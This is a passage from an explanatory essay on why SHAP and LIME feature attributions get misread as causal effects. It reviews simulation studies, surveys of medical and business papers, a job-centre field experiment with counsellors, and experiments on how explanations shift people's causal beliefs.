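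The drug example would score 0 for direction, because any increase in the dose raises the dose's attribution but lowers the true risk.

### Why accuracy is not enough

For each dataset, Wang and colleagues also trained models in four bands of accuracy, from 70–75% up to 85–90%. SHAP's direction alignment improved by an average of 0.104 with each step up in band. They conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. A model that predicts badly fails to capture part of the equation, so explanations of it will leave out that part too.

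I think high accuracy is "necessary" for correct attributions here only because the simulated outcomes contain so little noise. Suppose an outcome equals one feature plus noise with 99 times that feature's variance. The best possible model explains only 1% of the variation in the outcome. Fitted to a million rows, it still estimates the slope, which is 1, with a standard error of about 0.01, so its attributions have the right sign and almost exactly the right size. Low accuracy is a warning when a better model is possible, but researchers often don't know whether a better model is possible.

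Accuracy is not sufficient because very different models can predict about equally well. Leo Breiman, who also introduced permutation importance, named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's.

Correlated features increase the number of different models that predict almost equally well. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and the true equation is 0.7 times the first plus 0.3 times the second. A model with coefficients of 1.1 and −0.1 gives the second feature the wrong sign. Its predictions differ from the truth by 0.4 times the gap between the two features, which adds 0.16 × 0.02 = 0.0032 to the average squared error. The outcome's variance is about 1, so few analysts would notice. In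 a third of the simulated datasets the correlation was exactly 1, so the two columns were identical and no amount of data could separate their effects.

Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points of one another, and ranked each model's features by SHAP. In one extreme case, a feature ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another model for the same dataset. On average, a feature's highest and lowest ranks differed by about 10% of the number of features, or two places in a list of 20. Of the settings they varied, correlation reduced alignment the most. Squared terms and products of features reduced it less, and the number of features had little effect.

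### Do equally accurate models agree?

These results suggest fitting several equally accurate models and comparing their explanations, a check that does not require knowing the true equation. Wang and colleagues calculate the rank correlation between the feature rankings of each pair of models and call the average over all pairs explanation agreement. For comparison, they calculate prediction agreement, the share of cases to which two models assign the same label. The table gives the correlation of each measure with alignment across the datasets.

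| Method | Type of agreement | Correlation with direction alignment | Correlation with strength alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanation | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | Prediction | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| LIME | Explanation | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| LIME | Prediction | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Explanation agreement is a good guide to whether SHAP has ranked the features correctly, accounting for about 63% of the variation in strength alignment. It accounts for only about 11% of the variation in direction alignment, which is unsurprising because it compares rankings and ignores signs. But acting on a wrong sign will usually do more harm than swapping the second and third most important features.

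The check works when the models make different errors, because models that agree are then likely to be near the truth, but it fails when they share an error. Suppose the hospital in the drug example still has no record of severity but adds the patient's age to its data. Age is unrelated to the dose and raises risk by 0.3 points per standard deviation. With enough data, every accurate model will have a slope of about +0.5 for the dose and +0.3 for age. The dose will rank first in all of them, with an average absolute SHAP value of 0.56 against 0.24 for age.

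The true effect of the dose is −0.5, which is the same size, so the true equation ranks the two features in the same order. Explanation agreement and strength alignment would both be perfect, but every model would get the sign of the drug's effect wrong.

Averaging the explanations of several models has the same limitation. It is also unclear whether averaging helped in these simulations, because the review's main text reports that it improved SHAP's direction alignment, while the appendix reports a significant decline.

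*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) tries to account for unrecorded variables when it calculates a range for each feature's importance across the Rashomon set. A proof shows that the range contains the feature's importance to the true average outcome, and in partly simulated data the ranges were narrow enough to be useful. These ranges are an improvement on a single ranking, but they don't show what would happen if someone changed the feature.

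### The same confusion in medical journals

Medical researchers have also confused prediction with causation in studies that don't use SHAP. Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction or causality?*, reviewed 180 observational studies from January 2018 issues of highly ranked journals, 30 from each of six medical fields. They found the confusion in 46 studies (26%), including 18 of the 47 that aimed to predict (38%). The three examples they quote at length all use conventional regression.

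Their definition covers several faults. The most common, found in 25 of 127 causal studies, was choosing adjustment variables by how well they predicted the outcome. Eight causal studies reported measures of predictive performance, which are weak evidence that an estimated effect is right. Five prediction studies listed remaining confounding as a limitation, although confounding is not a flaw in a model used only for prediction.

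In 14 of the 47 prediction studies (30%), the researchers interpreted the features in their models as causes, which is the fault closest to misreading an attribution. With so few studies, the data are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 19% to 44%. The researchers often picked out features a patient could change and suggested changing them. One team that developed a dementia risk score wrote that a higher body mass index (BMI) had some protective effects. Ramspek and colleagues worry that readers will conclude that obesity is good for them.

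The two reviews selected papers and counted errors differently, so the gap between 42.5% and either 26% or 38% doesn't show that business researchers are more careless than medical ones. Wang and colleagues' business review selected papers because they used SHAP or LIME, while Ramspek and colleagues' medical review took observational studies of all kinds. The business review counts claims about association, which the medical review does not. The medical review counts faults in the choice of control variables, which have nothing to do with attributions. A statement that explanations apply only to the model takes a paper out of the business count, but a caution about remaining confounding can put a prediction study into the medical count.

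In each review, the confusion was less common in better-known journals. Ramspek and colleagues found none in the 30 studies from general medical journals, while the rate in other fields reached 40%. Of the studies without the confusion, 43% had an author from an epidemiology department, compared with 22% of the studies with it.

### Warnings next to advice

Many recent clinical papers warn that SHAP values are not causal. A few examples from 2026 show how a paper can include this warning and still interpret SHAP values as effects elsewhere, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

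Abegaz and Frietze (2026), in *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, use American health records to predict who will do well on semaglutide and related drugs for diabetes and obesity. They warn against reading attributions as causal effects in two figure captions, the discussion and the limitations. But in their conclusion they call starting weight and BMI "central determinants" of weight improvement, and list the duration of diabetes among the "key drivers" of blood-sugar control.

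Starting weight ranks high largely because Abegaz and Frietze define success as a BMI below 30 at follow-up. A patient whose BMI falls from 31 to 29.8 counts as a success, but one who goes from 40 to 32, losing a fifth of their body weight, does not. Abegaz and Frietze suggest that lighter patients may respond better to the drugs because their metabolism is healthier, but they also cite a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which heavier patients lost more weight. When they redefined success as losing at least 5% of body weight, the best AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.72.

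They hope such models will help identify the patients most likely to benefit. But everyone in the data took one of these drugs, so the models can estimate how a patient will do on treatment but not how the same patient would have done without it. A doctor deciding on treatment needs both estimates, as with the pneumonia patients.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulate prevention in *Non-invasive opportunistic screening for diabetes mellitus*. Their model uses 21 self-reported features to estimate whether a person has diabetes. They picked six features that people can change, and diet quality, sleep quality and alcohol ranked highest by SHAP. They set these three to the best values in the dataset for everyone the model had flagged, and the average estimated probability of diabetes fell from 50.4% to 45.9%. Changing all six lowered it to 45.2%, so the abstract reports that the top three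 capture about 85.5% of the reduction.

Zhang and colleagues say clearly that this is a change in the model's estimate, not the effect of an intervention. Yet the only reason to single out features that people can change is the hope that changing them would help. The data come from a single point in time, so some people may have improved their diet because they already had diabetes. The model also predicts poorly, with an AUC of 0.55 and a confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.61, which includes chance. Changing BMI had almost no effect on the estimate, so a prevention programme based on this ranking would put weight loss near the bottom, although excess weight is one of the best-established causes of type 2 diabetes.

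In *Atherogenic index of plasma and cardiovascular high-risk status*, Bai, Cai and colleagues (2026) chose their model's inputs to suit a causal reading. They left out age and sex so that the importance scores "could be interpreted as potential intervention targets", although they write in their limitations section that the design prevents causal inference. Leaving out age makes a causal reading harder to defend, because age raises both blood pressure and cardiovascular risk, and so confounds the relationship between them even though nobody can change it.

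The outcome is also a problem, because it is a predicted ten-year risk of at least 20% on World Health Organization charts rather than heart disease itself. The charts calculate that risk from features such as age, sex, smoking and blood pressure, so the model was learning to reproduce a formula. Its SHAP values show which of the remaining features help to reconstruct the formula's result.

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) keep to their warning much better in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*. They predict whether a cycle of fertility treatment will lead to a live birth, using 7,773 cycles from one Chinese hospital. The woman's age and embryo quality have the highest SHAP scores. They explain, in a section headed "Interpretability versus causality", that a high score is no evidence that changing the feature would change the chance of a birth. They recommend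 recording the model's eight features, repeating that these need not be the main causes, and using the predictions in counselling. This advice requires only that the model predict well.

The warning matters for the second-ranked feature in Fu and colleagues' own study, embryo quality. Its scale runs from 1 to 5 but also encodes how many embryos the doctors transferred. Level 3 is one high-quality embryo, and level 4 is two embryos, only one of them high-quality. A clinic that moved a patient from 3 to 4 would be adding a lower-quality embryo. Even in this paper, Fu and colleagues use causal language once or twice, as when they write that age "exerted a greater impact" on variation in outcomes.

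Papers sometimes contradict themselves within a few lines. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome* (2026), a study of brain haemorrhage, states that SHAP "does not infer causality" under the heading "SHAP and causal inference analysis". By contrast, *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline* (2026), a study of coronary artery calcium, describes its rankings as "model-attribution results rather than causal effects" and adds that correlated features may share credit.

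Under the rules for GPT-5.2, a paper with an explicit warning like Abegaz and Frietze's would not be classed as misuse. The business review may therefore miss some causal readings, even though its definition of misuse covers more than causation.

### Attributions as a source of hypotheses

The usual defence of these papers is that SHAP suggests hypotheses for later studies to test. Wang and colleagues agree, and recommend using attributions to propose hypotheses but not to confirm them. Komatsu (2026), a cardiologist, argues for this use at greater length in *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, with the example of Kawasaki disease, which doctors first recognised from a limited number of cases before anyone had a hypothesis to test. He wants reviewers to judge exploratory studies by whether their patterns are stable, reproducible and interpretable, rather than by how well the model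 predicts. Because SHAP rankings can differ between models, he recommends comparing several models and recalculating the scores on random resamples of the data.

I find the defence convincing when someone tests the hypothesis before anyone acts on it, because a wrong one then wastes only some research time. But stability is little help in judging which hypotheses are right. The misleading score for the drug dose would persist in every resample, and in an independent dataset from another hospital if the doctors there also gave higher doses to sicker patients.

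The kind of follow-up therefore matters a lot. Wang and colleagues praise a 2023 study by Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that predict whether a restaurant survives and then estimated the effects with causal forests, a method for estimating how effects vary between cases. On observational data, causal forests also need every confounder to be recorded, so an unrecorded one could mislead the researchers at both steps. Senoner and colleagues (2022) used SHAP to look for the production settings behind quality problems in semiconductor manufacturing, and then tested their hypotheses in actual production. This was a better test because changing a setting can expose a confounded association that a second analysis of the same records would confirm.

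Researchers who test only the top five features in a SHAP ranking can also miss a strong cause, because a feature that hardly varied in their data tends to rank low.

### SHAP in place of regression

Some researchers claim that SHAP can do more than suggest hypotheses. According to Wang and colleagues, Berger (2023), in a study of how volatility spreads along supply chains, advocates machine learning with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS" (ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear regression).

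A regression can only find the shapes that the analyst allows for. If an outcome is lowest in the middle of a feature's range and rises equally towards both ends, a fitted straight line will have a slope of zero. A flexible model can learn the curve, and a plot of the feature's SHAP values will show it. An analyst could find the same curve by adding a squared term to the regression, but would have to think of adding it.

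Switching between regression and SHAP does not solve confounding. In the drug example, both give the wrong sign for the drug's effect. Ramspek and colleagues' review shows that many people misread regressions too.

Switching from regression coefficients to SHAP values has drawbacks. A regression coefficient has a sign and a standard error, and is defined as the difference in the average outcome per unit of the feature, with the other listed variables held fixed. Economists have spent decades working out when that difference is a causal effect and what to do when it isn't. An average absolute SHAP value has no sign, depends on how much the feature varied, and usually comes without a standard error. The flexible model may also have shifted credit from one correlated feature to another, as XGBoost did with ad spend.

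Researchers who doubt that the relationships are linear can avoid these drawbacks with double machine learning, which uses the same flexible models and still produces a coefficient with a standard error. It too needs the confounders to be in the data. A simpler precaution is to run a traditional regression alongside the SHAP analysis. Hanauer and colleagues (2022) did this in a study of mispriced European shares, treating the regression as the trusted baseline and comparing the SHAP results with it.

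## Job counsellors shown SHAP explanations in a field experiment

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on how attributions affect people's judgements at work, which reviews of published papers cannot show. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union used a predictive model to judge which newly registered jobseekers were at risk of long-term unemployment (a year or more of involuntary unemployment). Some counsellors also saw SHAP attributions. When these listed a college education among the features raising someone's risk, the counsellors' judgements were less accurate.

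*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), a companion paper on the same experiment, describes the model as an XGBoost classifier with 95 features, 89 about the jobseeker and 6 about the job centre. The model rated each jobseeker's risk as low, medium or high. The counsellor could keep or replace this rating, and then recorded their confidence in the final rating on a scale from 1 to 5.

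The researchers randomised six job centres. At three, 79 counsellors saw the attributions, while the 77 counsellors at the other three saw only the model's score and rating. For a high rating, the display listed the six features that had raised the person's predicted risk the most. For a low rating, it listed the six that had lowered it the most, and for a medium rating, three of each. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

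### What counsellors seemed to believe

Wan and colleagues inferred the counsellors' beliefs from their behaviour at the three centres without SHAP. They used LASSO regression, which shrinks weak coefficients to zero and so leaves a short list of features.

One regression predicted the model's ratings, to show what pattern a counsellor might see in them. Nine features remained in the regression. The social integration subsidy, a welfare payment, had the largest coefficient for a high rating, at 1.16. College education was also associated with a high rating, but its coefficient was only 0.13.

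The other regression predicted whether counsellors lowered, kept or raised the model's rating. College education had by far the largest coefficients, which imply that the odds of a counsellor lowering a rating rather than raising it were about 2.3 times as high for graduates as for otherwise similar jobseekers. College education was the only feature that the two regressions linked to risk in opposite directions, so Wan and colleagues identified it as the point of conflict. In their reading, the model appeared to treat a degree as a cause of long-term unemployment, while the counsellors believed that a degree protects against it.

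Part of this conflict may come from the three-point scale, because counsellors can only lower a high rating and only raise a low one. If the model rates graduates as high-risk more often than other people, even counsellors who override at random will lower graduates' ratings more often. There is a hint of this problem in the companion paper, where the features that led counsellors to lower a rating include earlier long-term unemployment and the social integration subsidy. Counsellors are unlikely to have thought that either helps people find work. But the subsidy is missing from the corresponding list in the 2024 paper, although it raises the model's ratings far more than a degree does, so the scale is unlikely to explain the whole pattern for graduates.

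### Why a degree might raise the predicted risk

Neither paper explains why the model associated college education with higher risk. The association could have arisen in several ways even if having a degree doesn't make anyone less employable.

One is selection, because the data include only people who are out of work. Graduates may lose their jobs less often than others, and those who do become unemployed may be more likely to have a disadvantage that the service does not record, such as poor health or skills that only a shrinking industry needs. Unemployment would then be a collider, like the car that would not start.

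Another possibility resembles the asthma case. If counsellors had long assumed that graduates could manage alone, they may have offered them less training and fewer job referrals, and more graduates may have stayed unemployed as a result.

The way the service records unemployment may also matter. In the regression on the model's ratings, people with more past suspensions of their subsidy had a lower predicted risk. A suspension probably does little to attract employers, but it may give someone less reason to stay on the register. If graduates kept their registration up to date more carefully, their recorded spells of unemployment would be longer.

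A causal explanation is possible too, since graduates may hold out for a job that matches their degree.

### Accuracy and confidence

The main results cover 5,728 cases that the model rated as high-risk. A counsellor's final rating counted as accurate if it was high and the person became long-term unemployed, or if it was medium or low and the person did not. Wan and colleagues fitted the regression

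accuracy = γ₀ + γ₁ × SHAP + γ₂ × college + γ₃ × SHAP × college + controls,

where SHAP is 1 at the centres with attributions and 0 elsewhere. The variable "college" is 1 if college education was among the six features on the display, or would have been if the centre had shown them. The controls are the model's risk score and the quarter of the year.

The estimate of γ₁ is −0.035, so accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower at the SHAP centres when college education was not on the list. The estimate of γ₃ is −0.104, with a standard error of 0.030, so the gap was 10.4 points wider, at 13.9 points, when college education was on the list.

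Two more regressions distinguish ratings that the counsellors kept from ratings they overrode. Adding up the coefficients gives the following differences between centres with and without SHAP.

| High-risk cases | Accuracy (percentage points) | Confidence (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| College not listed, rating kept | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| College not listed, rating overridden | +2.3 | +0.10 |
| College listed, rating kept | −7.3 | +0.17 |
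| College listed, rating overridden | −19.2 | −0.06 |

Most of the loss occurred when counsellors overrode the model. Overriding was usually a mistake even without SHAP. At the centres without attributions, overridden ratings were 43 points less accurate than kept ones when college education would not have been on the list, but only 16 points less accurate when it would have been, so the counsellors' doubts about graduates were better founded than their other doubts. At the SHAP centres, the gap in college cases was 28 points, so counsellors there lost part of this advantage.

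Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When counsellors kept a high rating with college education on the list, those with SHAP were more confident but less often right than those without it. When they overrode such a rating, SHAP made almost no difference to their confidence, even though accuracy was 19 points lower. Wan and colleagues describe the effect on confidence as polarising, because the display raised confidence for kept ratings relative to overridden ones.

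### How much six job centres can show

The researchers calculated the standard errors from thousands of cases but randomised only six centres. They could have chosen the three SHAP centres in 20 ways, so a test that reshuffled the centres could not give a one-sided p-value below 1/20, or 0.05. The p-value they published for the college result is below 0.001, and they report no adjustment for the grouping of cases within centres.

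Comparing college cases with other cases removes differences between centres that affect both equally, but not differences that affect only graduates. For example, the covid-19 pandemic began in the middle of the experiment and may have hit graduate jobs harder around some centres than others.

The results count against the simplest version of this explanation. If the only difference had been that graduates near the SHAP centres found it harder to get work, high ratings that the counsellors kept would have been right more often there, but they were right less often. Lower accuracy among both kept and overridden ratings suggests that the counsellors were worse at telling which graduates would find work. Separating kept from overridden ratings has a weakness, though. The display may have influenced which ratings counsellors overrode, so the overridden cases at the two sets of centres may involve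 different kinds of people. The overall difference of 10.4 points does not have this problem.

The college result also concerns one subgroup. *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), an earlier report on the field intervention, found that explanations had a small positive effect on confidence and a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. Both findings can be true if the harm is limited to certain cases. But harm in a subgroup is more likely to be a chance result when researchers find it after seeing little effect overall, so another experiment should test the college result before an employment service relies on it.

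### Causal misreading or distraction?

Wan and colleagues call their explanation "causal overattribution". In their account, the display draws the counsellor's attention to a feature whose effect seems wrong. The counsellor then gives that feature too much weight as a cause and neglects other information about the jobseeker. In the companion paper's example, a display lists "56+" as raising someone's risk, and a counsellor could easily mistake this for evidence that being over 56 makes it harder to find a job.

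The experiment did not measure whether counsellors drew such conclusions. A surprising feature could also lower their accuracy just by distracting them. A counsellor who has seen many graduates find work quickly may expect the same of the next one, and so be puzzled by the display without thinking about causes at all. That would leave less time to consider the person's health, work history or motivation. Both accounts predict lower accuracy when college education is on the list.

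Researchers could separate these explanations by listing a surprising feature that nobody would mistake for a cause, such as the job centre's internal code number. If accuracy fell by as much, distraction would be enough to explain the drop. Researchers could also ask counsellors whether the same jobseeker would find work sooner without the degree, much as lay readers have been asked about causes in laboratory experiments.

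The companion paper examines the opposite case, where the display matches what counsellors seem to believe. It infers seven features that influenced their final ratings, including age and the social integration subsidy. When the display showed none of these seven, confidence was 0.25 points lower at the SHAP centres than at the others. When it showed at least four, confidence was 0.03 points higher. The paper interprets this as confirmation bias, but most of the difference comes from lower confidence when none of the seven features were shown. The paper acknowledges that the inferred beliefs are uncertain, because counsellors had seen the model's rating before they gave their own. The seven features may partly reflect what influenced the model's ratings rather than what counsellors believed.

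The two papers suggest telling counsellors explicitly not to read the display as a causal process and explaining why the model associates a degree with higher risk. They also suggest giving counsellors feedback on how their ratings turned out, which they did not receive during the experiment. MIT LIDS's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* similarly reports that specialists in child-welfare screening mostly wanted to know why a model's prediction differed from their intuition. A list of six features can show that a counsellor and the model disagree about graduates without explaining why.

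### Tests on other professionals

The closest recent evidence on professionals comes from fraud detection. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight versions of Shapley values to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The participants reviewed 3,735 cases in a controlled setting. Each saw several versions in random order, as well as cases with no explanation.

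None of the versions reliably improved accuracy, but several raised confidence. With conditional Shapley values, the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence were 1.58 times as high as with no explanation, while the odds of a correct decision were 0.99 times as high. The accuracy estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval around 0.99 runs from about 0.7 to 1.4, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

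According to AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), an earlier study found that neither LIME nor SHAP improved fraud analysts' decisions compared with seeing the prediction alone. Like the job-centre experiment, these studies found that attributions can fail to help professionals, and the 2026 study also found that confidence can rise without accuracy. They did not test whether a feature that contradicts a person's beliefs makes decisions worse.

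A live experiment at a fashion company offers another explanation for bad overrides. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared two models that helped employees decide how many products to send to each shop. When employees felt very uncertain, they followed an interpretable model less often than an uninterpretable one of similar quality, and they made worse decisions. DeStefano and colleagues think employees rejected good recommendations because they overestimated how well they understood the process. This explanation does not fit the job counsellors especially well, because SHAP did not make them more confident when they overrode ratings with college education on the list.

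### Judging risk and choosing help

The job-centre experiment measured only how well counsellors judged who was at risk of staying unemployed, which does not require knowing the causes. If graduates with a certain history tend to stay unemployed, a high risk rating is appropriate whether the reason is selection, a lack of help or the degree itself. Misreading the explanations as causal could still make these judgements less accurate, because counsellors might reject a sound prediction if the causal story they read into it seemed absurd.

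Counsellors in this setting also face a causal question when they choose how to help a jobseeker. *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2020) studied an employment service where the risk assessment informs the choice of interventions. *Predicting, explaining, and understanding risk of long-term unemployment* (Martínez de Rituerto de Troya, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proposed a dashboard that would show Portuguese counsellors SHAP values to provide "actionable recourse" and better personalised interventions. SHAP values can serve that purpose only if they are causal effects. A counsellor who read the score for college education as an effect might advise a jobseeker against further study, which would be a mistake if the score came from selection.

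Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, sets out the difference formally. Let y₀ be a person's chance of finding work alone, and y₁ the chance with a programme such as coaching or training. The value of giving that person a place is

α(1 − y₀) + (1 − α)(y₁ − y₀),

where α is the weight a policymaker puts on helping the people at greatest risk, as opposed to raising employment the most. Suppose a programme would raise one person's chance from 20% to 25% and another's from 50% to 70%. The first is at greater risk, but the second would benefit four times as much. The second should get the place if α is below one third. A risk model estimates only y₀, and SHAP divides up that estimate without adding any information about y₁.

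Counsellors could instead see a prediction for each programme, as with the pair of risk models for pneumonia patients. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials of social policy, describes a Swiss experiment in which caseworkers received a report predicting how long each jobseeker would stay in stable employment after each available programme. The caseworkers remained free to choose the programme, and the reports had no effect.

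Rambjer studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in Sweden, where jobseekers met whichever caseworker the booking system happened to assign. The caseworkers saw a recommended type of support but no attributions. Their deviations from the algorithm targeted programmes less well at people at high risk and lowered employment, compared with following it strictly. Professionals can therefore override a model badly without being misled by an explanation. Overriding is not always a mistake, though. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, found that counsellors in Flanders appear to have valuable information of their own.

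Child-protection workers in Colorado made good use of a risk score without attributions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 children, in which teams decided which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. For about half of the families, the teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20, with no explanation of it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in these families, although the teams did not investigate more cases overall or more of the children with high scores.

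The score summarised a family's history and did not use the new allegation. Notes from the meetings suggest the score led teams to pay more attention to information the algorithm lacked, such as recent changes in the family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills think workers may have treated the score as a measure of risk and judged for themselves whether a visit would help. No group in the trial saw attributions, so it is unclear whether a list of features would have made that judgement easier or harder.

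## Experiments on whether explanations change causal beliefs

The job-centre researchers had to guess counsellors' beliefs about the causes of unemployment from their ratings. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, measured such beliefs more directly by asking 364 members of the public what they would advise a friend to do. Their two online experiments used counterfactual explanations, not attributions. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed a model's output, for example that a bank's model would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned £30,000.

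### Advising a friend on his salary

Participants imagined that a friend, Tom, had asked them how to get a higher salary. They then considered nine factors. An advanced degree and the choice between the public and private sectors could plausibly affect pay, while an office plant and a smart watch almost certainly do not. Expensive clothes and haircuts, several skiing trips a year and a penthouse flat are things people buy once they earn a lot. The ninth factor was hours of sleep.

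The first experiment randomly divided 93 people into three groups:

- The control group (30 people) read nothing about AI.
- The prediction group (31) learned that an AI system used such factors to predict whether someone earned at least £30,000, roughly the British median, and that its prediction for Tom was a lower salary.
- The explanation group (32) learned the same and also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor. For the office plant, it was that the system would have put Tom's salary at £30,000 or more if he had owned one.

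Everyone answered three questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they would expect employees with the factor to have a higher salary, how confident they were in that answer, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire the factor to raise his salary.

The penthouse shows why the first and third questions must be separate. Someone who rents one probably earns a lot, but renting one will not get Tom a raise. If explanations only convinced people that a factor predicts salary, the first rating should go up. The recommendation might reasonably go up a little too, because a factor associated with high pay is more likely to cause it than one that isn't. But if recommendations rise while the first rating stays the same, people have become more willing to act on the factor without believing that it predicts salary any better.

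This is roughly what happened. The table gives the p-values that Tešić and Hahn report for pairs of groups, including the groups in the second experiment that repeated the first.

| Groups compared | Predicts salary, first experiment | Recommend it, first experiment | Predicts salary, second experiment | Recommend it, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control and prediction | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
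| Prediction and explanation | 0.36 | below 0.001 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Control and explanation | 0.002 | below 0.001 | 0.001 or less | below 0.001 |

Wherever two groups differed significantly, the group with more information about the AI system gave the higher ratings. The ratings were too skewed for the model Tešić and Hahn first tried, so they used rank-based tests (Kruskal–Wallis across all groups and Wilcoxon for pairs) and corrected for multiple comparisons.

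In the first experiment, the effect on recommendations for the degree and the sector was not significant (p = 0.12). People in the control group already recommended these two strongly, which left little room for an increase. The overall effect came from the other seven factors, such as the haircuts and the plant, which would be least likely to help Tom.

Tešić and Hahn report an effect size of 0.03 for the first experiment, which they call relatively small. This means a person's group accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings. Much of the remaining variation is between factors, because people rate a degree far above an office plant. The shift for a single factor may therefore be more noticeable than one would expect from the 3% figure.

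The standard formula gives 0.03 if each of the 837 ratings (93 people times nine factors) counts as a separate observation. For recommendations, where the test statistic is 27, the calculation is (27 − 2)/(837 − 3). If the tests also counted the ratings this way, their p-values are only approximate. One person's nine ratings are likely to resemble each other, which can make p-values too small, but the large differences between factors can make them too large.

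Comparing the first and third questions also has a weakness. The first question is about employees in general, while the third question and the explanations are about Tom. Some participants may have treated the explanations as information about Tom without changing their minds about what causes high salaries.

### A note about correlation

The second experiment tested whether a warning could prevent the effect. Tešić and Hahn used the same materials with 271 people in six groups. The control, prediction and explanation groups had 46, 44 and 46 people without a warning, and 45, 46 and 44 with one.

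The warning appeared on its own page, and participants saw a reminder of it before they answered the questions. The explanation group's warning began "AI systems learn correlations in data". It then stated that the factors might be correlated with a higher salary without causing it, and that the explanations also described correlations the system had found. The prediction group's warning omitted the part about explanations. The control group read a general note that correlation does not imply causation.

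In the explanation group, people who read the note gave lower recommendations than people who did not (p = 0.01). Their recommendations were about the same as those of people who had seen only a prediction (p = 0.63), but still higher than those in either control group (p = 0.002 or less). The note made no significant difference to recommendations in the control group or the prediction group, or to any group's views of how well the factors predict salary.

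The note therefore removed roughly the effect that the explanations had added, but not the effect of the prediction itself. Unlike in the first experiment, people who learned only that an AI system used a factor were already more willing than the control group to recommend that factor.

Participants may have lowered their ratings because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The prediction group's result counts against this, since those people read nearly the same note and did not respond to it, although they also had less to correct. A bigger drawback is that such a note contains no information about which factors are causes. Recommendations fell for almost all nine factors, and the note gives readers no reason to doubt the effect of an office plant more than that of a degree.

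It is unclear how long either effect lasts, because participants answered everything in one session of about nine minutes. They were members of the public in Britain and Ireland who rated their familiarity with AI at 2.9 out of 7 on average, so doctors or data scientists might respond differently. Nobody's salary depended on the advice, and the note was much harder to miss than a sentence in a figure caption. Although they tested neither idea, Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to have at least as large an effect on beliefs about unfamiliar topics, where people start with weaker beliefs, and perhaps a smaller one when an explanation changes several factors at once.

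### What lay readers infer from attribution charts

These experiments also don't show how people interpret a SHAP chart, because no participant saw one. To base a decision on an attribution, a reader has to infer from the score what the model would predict if the input were different, and then infer from that prediction what would happen in the world. A counterfactual explanation already states what the model would predict, so the salary experiments tested only the second inference.

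People can get the first inference wrong. Even in a linear model, a feature can score −1 because higher values raise the prediction and this person's value is unusually low, or because higher values lower the prediction and this person's value is unusually high. People therefore can't tell from the score alone whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the prediction.

In *Explanation Navigator*, the closest recent test of how people read SHAP scores, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an applicant for a higher credit-card limit. All nine could use a SHAP chart to identify the most important features and which of them had lowered the applicant's score. But four also thought the chart showed how increasing a feature would affect the model's output, and three used it to work out what the applicant should change. One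 of them said of three features with negative contributions, "so their values were low and we need to increase them".

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky". An explanation leaves out how it was made, and readers who need that information to answer their question tend to fill the gap with their own assumptions. Further explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct the interviewees' mistakes. One interviewee used two kinds of chart and took their apparent agreement as proof of having read the first correctly.

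The researchers then built a chatbot that explains why the current explanation cannot answer the user's question and then offers one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, the chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. As with Tešić and Hahn's note, people made fewer mistakes when they were told the limits of an explanation while reading it. The two remedies could work against each other, however. When a user wants to know what to change, one suitable replacement for a SHAP chart is a counterfactual explanation, the kind that made people more willing to recommend haircuts and office plants. It would correct the first inference but might encourage a mistake in the second.

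Evidence on the second inference comes from Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, a guide to designing explanations for people without technical knowledge. In 2019 they interviewed 32 such people in the Vancouver area, using paper mock-ups of different kinds of explanation. In one of the four tasks, participants imagined using an AI system to predict their risk of diabetes. Everyone understood a bar chart of attributions immediately. Some assumed the scores were causal, usually when looking for a way to improve the predicted outcome. Jin and colleagues do not report how many did so.

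One participant saw that body weight had a higher score than exercise and planned to eat differently instead of going to the gym every day. Another would "just focus on blood sugar" if calorie intake had a lower score. Both participants overlooked mediators. Exercise reduces the risk of diabetes partly by reducing weight, and what people eat affects their blood sugar. A model that includes weight and blood sugar may therefore give exercise and calories low scores, as with the commuter's alarm setting. The plans would not follow from the scores even if the model had learned every effect correctly.

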